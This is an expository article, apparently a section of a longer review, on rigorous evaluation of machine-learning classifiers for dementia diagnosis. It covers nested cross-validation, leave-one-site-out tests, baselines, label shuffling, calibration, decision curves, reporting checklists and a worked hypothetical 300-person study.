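Nested cross-validation prevents researchers from tuning a classifier to the test data, which splitting by person alone does not. Suppose a team has data from 300 people and wants to compare 20 settings, such as how many brain measurements to keep. It divides the people into five parts and sets one part of 60 aside. Within the other 240, it runs an ordinary five-fold cross-validation for each setting, selecting features from scratch every time, and picks the best setting. It then retrains the classifier on all 240 people and tests it once on the 60. Repeating this for each of the five parts takes 505 training runs in total and tests everyone without letting anyone's data influence the choices behind their own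 prediction.

The five rounds may pick different settings, so the accuracy describes the whole procedure rather than a single classifier. To get a final classifier, the team runs the inner procedure once more on all 300 people.

Nested cross-validation prevents the inflated accuracy that Vabalas and colleagues produced by selecting features using data from all participants, including those used for testing. It does not correct for choices that the team makes outside the procedure. If the team gets a disappointing score, tries another type of network and runs everything again, it has started tuning to the test data.

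### Leaving out one hospital at a time

After a random split, a classifier can benefit from recognising which hospital a scan came from. Leave-one-site-out testing, which Belloli and colleagues used for EEG, prevents this by holding out each hospital in turn. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) recommends the same approach, called internal–external cross-validation, for data from several studies.

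The spread of results between hospitals is as useful as the average, but part of it is chance. If a classifier were 88% accurate everywhere and researchers tested it on 30 people at each of ten hospitals, the best and worst results would typically differ by about 18 percentage points. If 300 people came from 50 hospitals, each would have an average of only six, so leaving out groups of hospitals or one scanner manufacturer at a time would be better.

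Harmonisation can undermine a test on a held-out hospital. If researchers run ComBat on all hospitals together, the held-out hospital's scans help to determine the correction. The test is then fair only if a new hospital could supply a similar batch of scans before using the classifier. If the ComBat model also includes the diagnosis, the scans are corrected using the very labels the classifier is meant to predict.

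Testing a classifier on hospitals left out of training cannot expose a gap in the data that all the hospitals share. Every ADNI hospital applies the same entry rules, so this test cannot show how the classifier would perform on patients those rules exclude, such as those with strokes or depression.

### Simple baselines

A complicated classifier should do better than a simple baseline on the same people. Two baselines are particularly useful in dementia research. One uses only age and sex, which would have separated patients from controls with an AUC of about 0.76 in the Dutch memory-clinic data. The other, for brain scans, uses only the volume of the hippocampus.

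Altun and Cetinok's published averages and standard deviations allow an estimate of the second baseline. If the volumes follow normal distributions, hippocampal volume alone would give an AUC between 0.88 and 0.91. Their scan-only model, which also used other brain measurements, had an AUC of 0.901, so the other measurements may have added almost nothing.

Studies that use hospital data need further baselines, such as predictions from the scanner model or from whether the patient received contrast agent. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared people with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52 when the groups were also similar in scanner and in how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray. The network had apparently learned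 almost nothing about fractures beyond what these records already contained.

Baselines can reveal a shortcut only if someone has recorded it as a variable. Nobody had done this for background noise in the Pitt recordings, and researchers found that shortcut only through an experiment on silence.

### Shuffled diagnoses

Shuffling the diagnoses, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did with voice recordings, can expose leakage in any evaluation. Researchers should rerun everything from feature selection onwards for each of a few hundred shuffles. If the groups are the same size, an average accuracy well above 50% means that information is leaking.

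Researchers must give all of one person's recordings the same shuffled label. If they shuffled the label of each recording separately, recognising the speaker would no longer predict the label, and the test would not detect the leak.

Shuffling diagnoses across the whole dataset does not detect confounding. If patients are older than controls, shuffling removes the link between diagnosis and everything else, including age, so a classifier that only estimates age will score 50% on the shuffled data and much more on the real data. Researchers can instead shuffle diagnoses only among people of similar age, or only within each hospital. The scores on the shuffled data then show how well a classifier could do from age or hospital alone.

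### Freezing the classifier

Before an external test, researchers should fix every step between the raw measurement and the diagnosis, including the version of the brain-measurement software, the averages used for rescaling, the treatment of missing values and the cut-off. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing the cut-off after seeing the results exaggerates accuracy, especially in small studies. Lepcha and colleagues went further than most by registering their plan in advance, making design decisions at three scheduled points using only validation data from ADNI, and then locking the model.

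Some preparation steps can still adapt to new data. Rescaling a PET scan by its own average brightness needs only that scan, so a clinic could do it for its first patient. But rescaling a blood protein by the new cohort's average, as Zandi did, needs a group of local patients, and the result depends on which patients are in that group.

Retraining the same kind of network on a second cohort produces another internal result, not external validation, because the network learns the new cohort's scanners, patients and labelling habits. A good score shows that the design works on more than one dataset, but not that a finished classifier will work on patients from another cohort. Hüppi and colleagues' models predicted decline about as well when trained and tested within OASIS-3 as when trained and tested within ADNI, but models generally did worse when tested on the other cohort.

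Published papers don't always make clear whether researchers applied a trained model unchanged to an external cohort or trained a new model on it. *MVMGNN* reports 89.9% accuracy for Alzheimer's disease against normal cognition in ADNI, 87.5% in AIBL and 80.4% in OASIS, under the heading of external validation. The paper states that AIBL and OASIS played no part in training or testing on ADNI and served to assess the reproducibility of the "modeling strategy". This description fits either approach. The paper doesn't say which one Yao and colleagues used, and its limitations section concludes that generalisation to external datasets still needs validation. The 87.5% is therefore weak evidence that the network trained on ADNI transfers to AIBL.

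Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues state that they applied their ADNI models to AIBL and OASIS-3 without further training. *MEMOIR-VLM* (2026) describes a network that separated dementia from normal cognition with a balanced accuracy of 91.3% in ADNI. In OASIS-3, without any training there, its balanced accuracy was 78.7% and its AUC 0.889. If scores in each group are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.889 limits balanced accuracy to about 81%, so a badly placed cut-off explains only about two of the 13 points lost. The rest came from poorer ranking of participants, which a new cut-off would not fix.

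Loose definitions of external validation add to the confusion. Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, defined it as testing a model on data not used to develop it. Taken literally, this includes testing on a randomly held-out fifth of the original cohort.

### Choosing the patients

The best external test is on consecutive patients from the setting where doctors would use the classifier. Researchers enrol everyone referred during a fixed period who meets the entry criteria, including people with mild cognitive impairment, other dementias, psychiatric illness or no impairment. This prevents the researchers from choosing clear-cut cases, even unintentionally.

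Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which studies that did not recruit consecutively overestimated diagnostic accuracy by 50%. This presumably refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, since an accuracy of 90% cannot rise by half. If so, a test that appeared to have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a true sensitivity and specificity of about 88%. This average effect is much smaller than that of recruiting patients and controls separately.

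The doctors who make the diagnoses should not see the classifier's output. They also should not see the scan it analyses if they can diagnose reliably by another method. If they see either, their diagnoses will tend to agree with the classifier, as may have happened in Southampton.

Researchers also have to decide how to count scans that the classifier cannot process or classifies with low confidence. Leaving them out usually inflates the classifier's measured accuracy. A strict alternative, which Pavlou and colleagues call "intention to diagnose", counts each unclear result as an error. In a meta-analysis of heart scans, this gave an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other methods. Leming and colleagues' network was 90.2% accurate on the 29% of scans it classified with high confidence, but the strict method would put its accuracy at just over a quarter. This method is too harsh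 for a tool designed to leave difficult cases to the doctor. A table with a separate row for unclear results would let readers judge both the classifier's accuracy and how often it gives a clear result.

Results by subgroup can reveal problems that an average hides, such as a classifier that labels most patients with Lewy body dementia as having Alzheimer's disease. Researchers should choose the subgroups beforehand and include each diagnosis, age band, sex and type of scanner. Estimates for small subgroups will still be imprecise. If a classifier is right about 16 of 20 patients with Lewy body dementia, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in that group runs from 58% to 92%.

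### When the ranking holds but the probabilities are wrong

Suppose researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of Alzheimer's patients and cognitively normal people. Its AUC is 0.90, and its predicted probabilities are accurate in that sample. Doctors then use it in a clinic where 20% of patients have Alzheimer's disease, and the scores within each group have the same distribution as before.

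The AUC is still 0.90, but the odds of disease in the clinic are 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1, so each patient's true odds are a quarter of the predicted odds.

| Predicted probability | Share who have the disease |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 83% |

The classifier predicts an average probability of 35%, but only 20% of the patients have the disease. A doctor who told a patient that the risk was 80% would be badly wrong.

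Calibration measures this kind of error. If q is the predicted probability and p the observed frequency among people with that prediction, a simple description of the relationship is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × log(q/(1 − q))

The slope b is 1 when predictions are spread correctly. The intercept a, which statisticians usually estimate with b fixed at 1, is 0 when predictions are right on average. In the example, b is 1 and a is log(1/4), or −1.39. The negative intercept means the predictions are too high.

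An overfitted classifier typically has a calibration slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, 75% of people given a 90% probability of disease have it, as do 25% of people given a 10% probability. The classifier ranks the two groups correctly, but its predicted probabilities are too extreme.

Two numbers cannot describe every error, because predictions can be too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend a calibration plot, with predicted values on the horizontal axis, observed values on the vertical axis and a smooth curve through the data. The curve of a well-calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because a program that gave every patient in this clinic a probability of 20% would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish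 patients with the disease from those without it.

### Recalibration

In the example, the clinic can correct the predictions by subtracting 1.39 from each patient's log-odds. This is called recalibration, and it leaves the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged. If the slope is also wrong, the clinic can estimate both a and b from its own patients.

The precision of the correction depends on the local data. With 200 patients, of whom 40 have the disease, the estimated intercept would be uncertain by about 0.46 in either direction. A patient whose true probability was 50% could receive a corrected value from 39% to 61%. The clinic should also test the recalibrated classifier on patients who were not used to recalibrate it. A paper should report the results before and after recalibration, since only the earlier results show how the frozen classifier performed.

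Recalibration cannot help if the new patients are harder to rank. If the second cohort defines the disease differently, recalibration will adjust the probabilities to the new definition without making the classifier better at recognising cases that meet it.

### Decision curves

Researchers need to weigh missed cases against false alarms to judge whether predictions are good enough to act on. A decision curve does this using the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who refers patients for an amyloid scan when their risk is 20% or more is willing to scan four people without the disease to find one who has it. At that threshold, each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive.

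With a threshold t, the net benefit among n patients is

true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients for the classifier in the example, before and after recalibration. Referring nobody always scores 0.

| Threshold | Refer everyone | Original probabilities | Recalibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 141 | 153 |
| 20% | 0 | 101 | 126 |
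| 50% | −600 | 16 | 72 |
| 60% | −1,000 | −6 | 58 |

At a threshold of 20%, the recalibrated classifier is as useful as finding 126 of the 200 cases with no false alarms. The original probabilities are only as useful as finding 101, because they lead doctors to refer too many healthy people. At 60%, doctors would do better to refer nobody than to use the original probabilities, even though the AUC is 0.90 throughout. A decision curve plots these values across the range of thresholds doctors might reasonably choose.

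A decision curve depends on how common the disease is, so a curve from a research sample with equal groups is a poor guide to a model's usefulness in a clinic. Doctors in a memory clinic already have cognitive tests, so it is not enough to show that the model is more useful than referring everyone or nobody. Researchers should add a curve for decisions based on those tests alone.

### Measuring how different two cohorts are

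A good external result is stronger evidence that a model generalises if the second cohort differs from the first. Researchers can measure the difference by training another classifier to predict which cohort each person comes from, using the same inputs as the diagnostic classifier. A cross-validated AUC near 0.5 means that this classifier cannot tell the cohorts apart, and an AUC near 1 means that it almost always can. Running the analysis separately on patients and on controls prevents a difference in the proportion of patients from raising the AUC.

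A high AUC for identifying the cohort shows that the cohorts differ but not that the difference matters for diagnosis, because small differences add up across measurements. If a new scanner made every hippocampus look 5% smaller, as in the earlier example, that measurement alone would identify the cohort with an AUC of only 0.61. With ten independent measurements, each shifted by the same fraction of its standard deviation, the AUC would be 0.82, and with 100 it would be 0.998. (Real brain measurements are correlated, so the AUC would rise more slowly.) Researchers should therefore check which measurements identify the cohort and whether the diagnostic classifier relies on them.

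A classifier passes a real test of transfer when its accuracy holds in a cohort whose measurements are easy to tell apart from those of the first. When the cohorts look alike, the test mostly repeats the internal one on new people. If accuracy falls between such similar cohorts, the cause may be overfitting, chance or a difference in how patients were labelled, and comparing the measurements cannot detect a difference in labels.

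The same kind of classifier gives each person a probability of belonging to the first cohort, which Birkenbihl and colleagues used to match participants. Researchers can also estimate how much of a loss in performance is due to differences between the two groups. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 heart disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences between the participants raised the external figure to 0.68. About a third of the loss therefore arose because the new participants, who came from clinical trials, were more alike and so harder to rank by risk.

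### Reporting and bias guidelines

Several checklists cover these practices for different purposes. TRIPOD+AI, which replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, lists 27 items that a paper should report about a prediction model, whether the model uses ordinary statistics or machine learning. Under its definitions, the evaluation data must not include anyone from the training data and should represent the people for whom doctors will use the model. A poor study can still satisfy every item if it describes its weaknesses fully.

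STARD is the equivalent for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its items include whether researchers recruited consecutive patients, whether they chose the cut-off beforehand, how severe the patients' disease was, and which other diagnoses the comparison group had. Reporting the last two would make a missing MCI group obvious. STARD-AI, an extension for AI tests published in 2025, adds items on how researchers assembled and divided their data.

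PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging studies rather than writing them. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it. Both sets cover participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* explains that the analysis questions deal with sample size, missing data, leakage and overfitting. Judging development and evaluation separately is useful because a badly developed classifier can still receive a sound external test.

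According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a high risk of bias in a single area is enough for a high overall rating. A study that omitted a calibration plot and one that put scans from the same people in both the training and test sets could therefore both be rated "high risk", although these flaws have very different effects on reported accuracy.

QUADAS-2 addresses similar issues for diagnostic tests. Its questions on patient selection are the most relevant to single-cohort studies because they cover whether patients were recruited consecutively and whether patients and controls were recruited separately. None of these checklists can detect a shortcut that the researchers did not notice.

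### The memory-clinic consensus

General checklists do not specify what an imaging tool should do in a memory clinic. In *From research to clinical practice*, Clarke, Huybrechts and colleagues (2025) tried to fill that gap with Neuro-AIM, a project run by the imaging group of the Deep Dementia Phenotyping (DEMON) Network. *npj Digital Medicine* published the final version in October 2026.

Dementia Researcher's *AI Neuroimaging Tools for Memory Clinics* (2026) describes a study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and see the group's views between rounds. The researchers first searched for existing guidance and found 18 guidelines and 12 policy or legal frameworks on AI in healthcare. Five applied to brain imaging and none to the particular needs of memory clinics. The 16 voting panel members were six clinicians, six academic researchers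 and four people from industry. A patient representative helped shape the questions.

The panel agreed on eight statements about the purpose of the tools, their quality and testing, how they should work with clinicians, and privacy and ethics. Six reached strong consensus (agreement above 70%) and two reached moderate consensus (between 50% and 69%).

Fourteen members completed all three rounds. If all 14 voted on a statement, ten votes were enough for strong consensus, even if the other four experts disagreed. The statements are best read as the considered opinion of a small group, a quarter of whom came from industry. They give developers and clinics a common starting point, but they are not evidence that tools built to follow them will be accurate.

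### Whether an external test validates a model

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model can never be "validated". Patients differ between hospitals, measurements differ between machines and doctors, and both change over time, so one external test measures a model's performance only in one setting at one time. They also question journals that require an external validation with every new model, because this encourages researchers to report one favourable result from a convenient dataset.

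Testing a model in many places shows how much its performance can vary. Researchers tested a model of the risk of death from covid-19 in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new cohort's result would probably fall, was 0.63 to 0.87. A team with only one of those cohorts could have found the model excellent or poor. Calibration varied even more. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths had a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89, so the model could predict about four times as many deaths as occurred in one place and about half as many as occurred in another.

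A model's calibration can also worsen over time. Between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality after heart surgery in Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average mortality predicted by the EuroSCORE model rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The model's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that a hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, then monitor and update it. This advice is sound but hard for a memory clinic to follow. They cite a rule of thumb that testing a model requires at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. A clinic that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease in 60 people a year would need 20 to 40 months to find that many, and might have replaced its scanner by then. Clinics that use the same scanners and diagnostic procedures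 could pool their patients, though this would hide differences between the clinics.

Monitoring a diagnostic tool is also difficult because doctors' diagnoses may start to follow its output once they see it. Its measured accuracy would then rise even though the tool had not improved. A clinic could avoid this by having specialists diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the output, or by confirming some diagnoses with amyloid tests.

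These arguments weaken the case for treating a single external test as proof of success, but such a test can still reveal failures. The scan classifiers' losses of 11 to 20 points in OASIS were enough to show that they were not ready, without a local test in every hospital. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, though they would not guarantee good results at the next one. The practical disagreement is mostly about emphasis. External tests in several contrasting cohorts can eliminate weak classifiers with little effort, and local testing can then concentrate on the few that remain.

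The terminology has begun to change. Collins and colleagues use "evaluation" instead of "validation" in TRIPOD+AI, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may mistake "validated" for a sign of approval for clinical use.

### A 300-person study with 94% accuracy

A hypothetical paper reports 94% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation for separating Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, with a seemingly reassuring 95% confidence interval of 91% to 96%. The study used several MRI scans per person from 150 patients and 150 controls in one research cohort, and included nobody with mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

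Another team obtains the code and repeatedly shuffles the diagnoses between people, keeping one diagnosis per person. Accuracy centres on 72% instead of the 50% expected by chance, so information about the test data must be leaking into training. The team finds that the paper split the data by scan rather than by person and used everyone's data, including the test data, to select brain measurements. It corrects these faults one at a time, then tests the frozen classifier on 400 consecutive patients at a memory clinic. All the numbers are invented, but each loss of accuracy is of a plausible size.

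| Evaluation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 94% |
| Each person's scans kept together | 90% |
| Feature selection and tuning nested as well | 87% |
| Each hospital left out in turn | 85% |
| Memory clinic, Alzheimer's disease against no impairment | 82% |
| Memory clinic, all 400 patients | 67% |

Faulty evaluation accounts for seven points of the loss, unfamiliar hospitals for two, and the new clinic for three. The largest drop, 15 points, comes from including the kinds of patients the original study left out.

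Age and sex give 58% accuracy in the research cohort, so age is not the main problem. But hippocampal volume alone gives 81% when the team leaves out each hospital in turn, only four points below the classifier's 85%. If the two methods disagree on 36 of the 300 people, the classifier is correct for 24 of them and hippocampal volume for the other 12. Two equally accurate methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

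In the clinic, the classifier flags the following patients as having Alzheimer's disease:

| Clinic diagnosis | Patients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's dementia | 100 | 80 |
| MCI | 140 | 63 |
| Other dementias | 60 | 33 |
| No impairment | 100 | 16 |

Only 80 of the 192 flags (42%) match a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. Labelling nobody as having the disease would have been 75% accurate, better than the classifier's 67%. Some of the 63 people with MCI may be in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, and amyloid tests would show how many. The 33 flags among people with other dementias are more concerning, because they suggest that the classifier responds to brain shrinkage in general.

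The probabilities are also too high, averaging 47% when a quarter of the patients have Alzheimer's dementia. The team could recalibrate them on half of the patients and check the result on the other half, but this would not help the classifier tell one dementia from another.

The flags could still be useful. Of the 208 patients without a flag, 20 (10%) have Alzheimer's dementia. By net benefit, following the flags is better than treating everyone alike if the doctor would act at a probability of Alzheimer's dementia between about 10% and 42%. The threshold for ordering an amyloid blood test could fall within that range, because the test is cheap and safe. For a drug with serious side effects, a doctor would want a probability well above 42%, and acting on the flags alone would do more harm than good.
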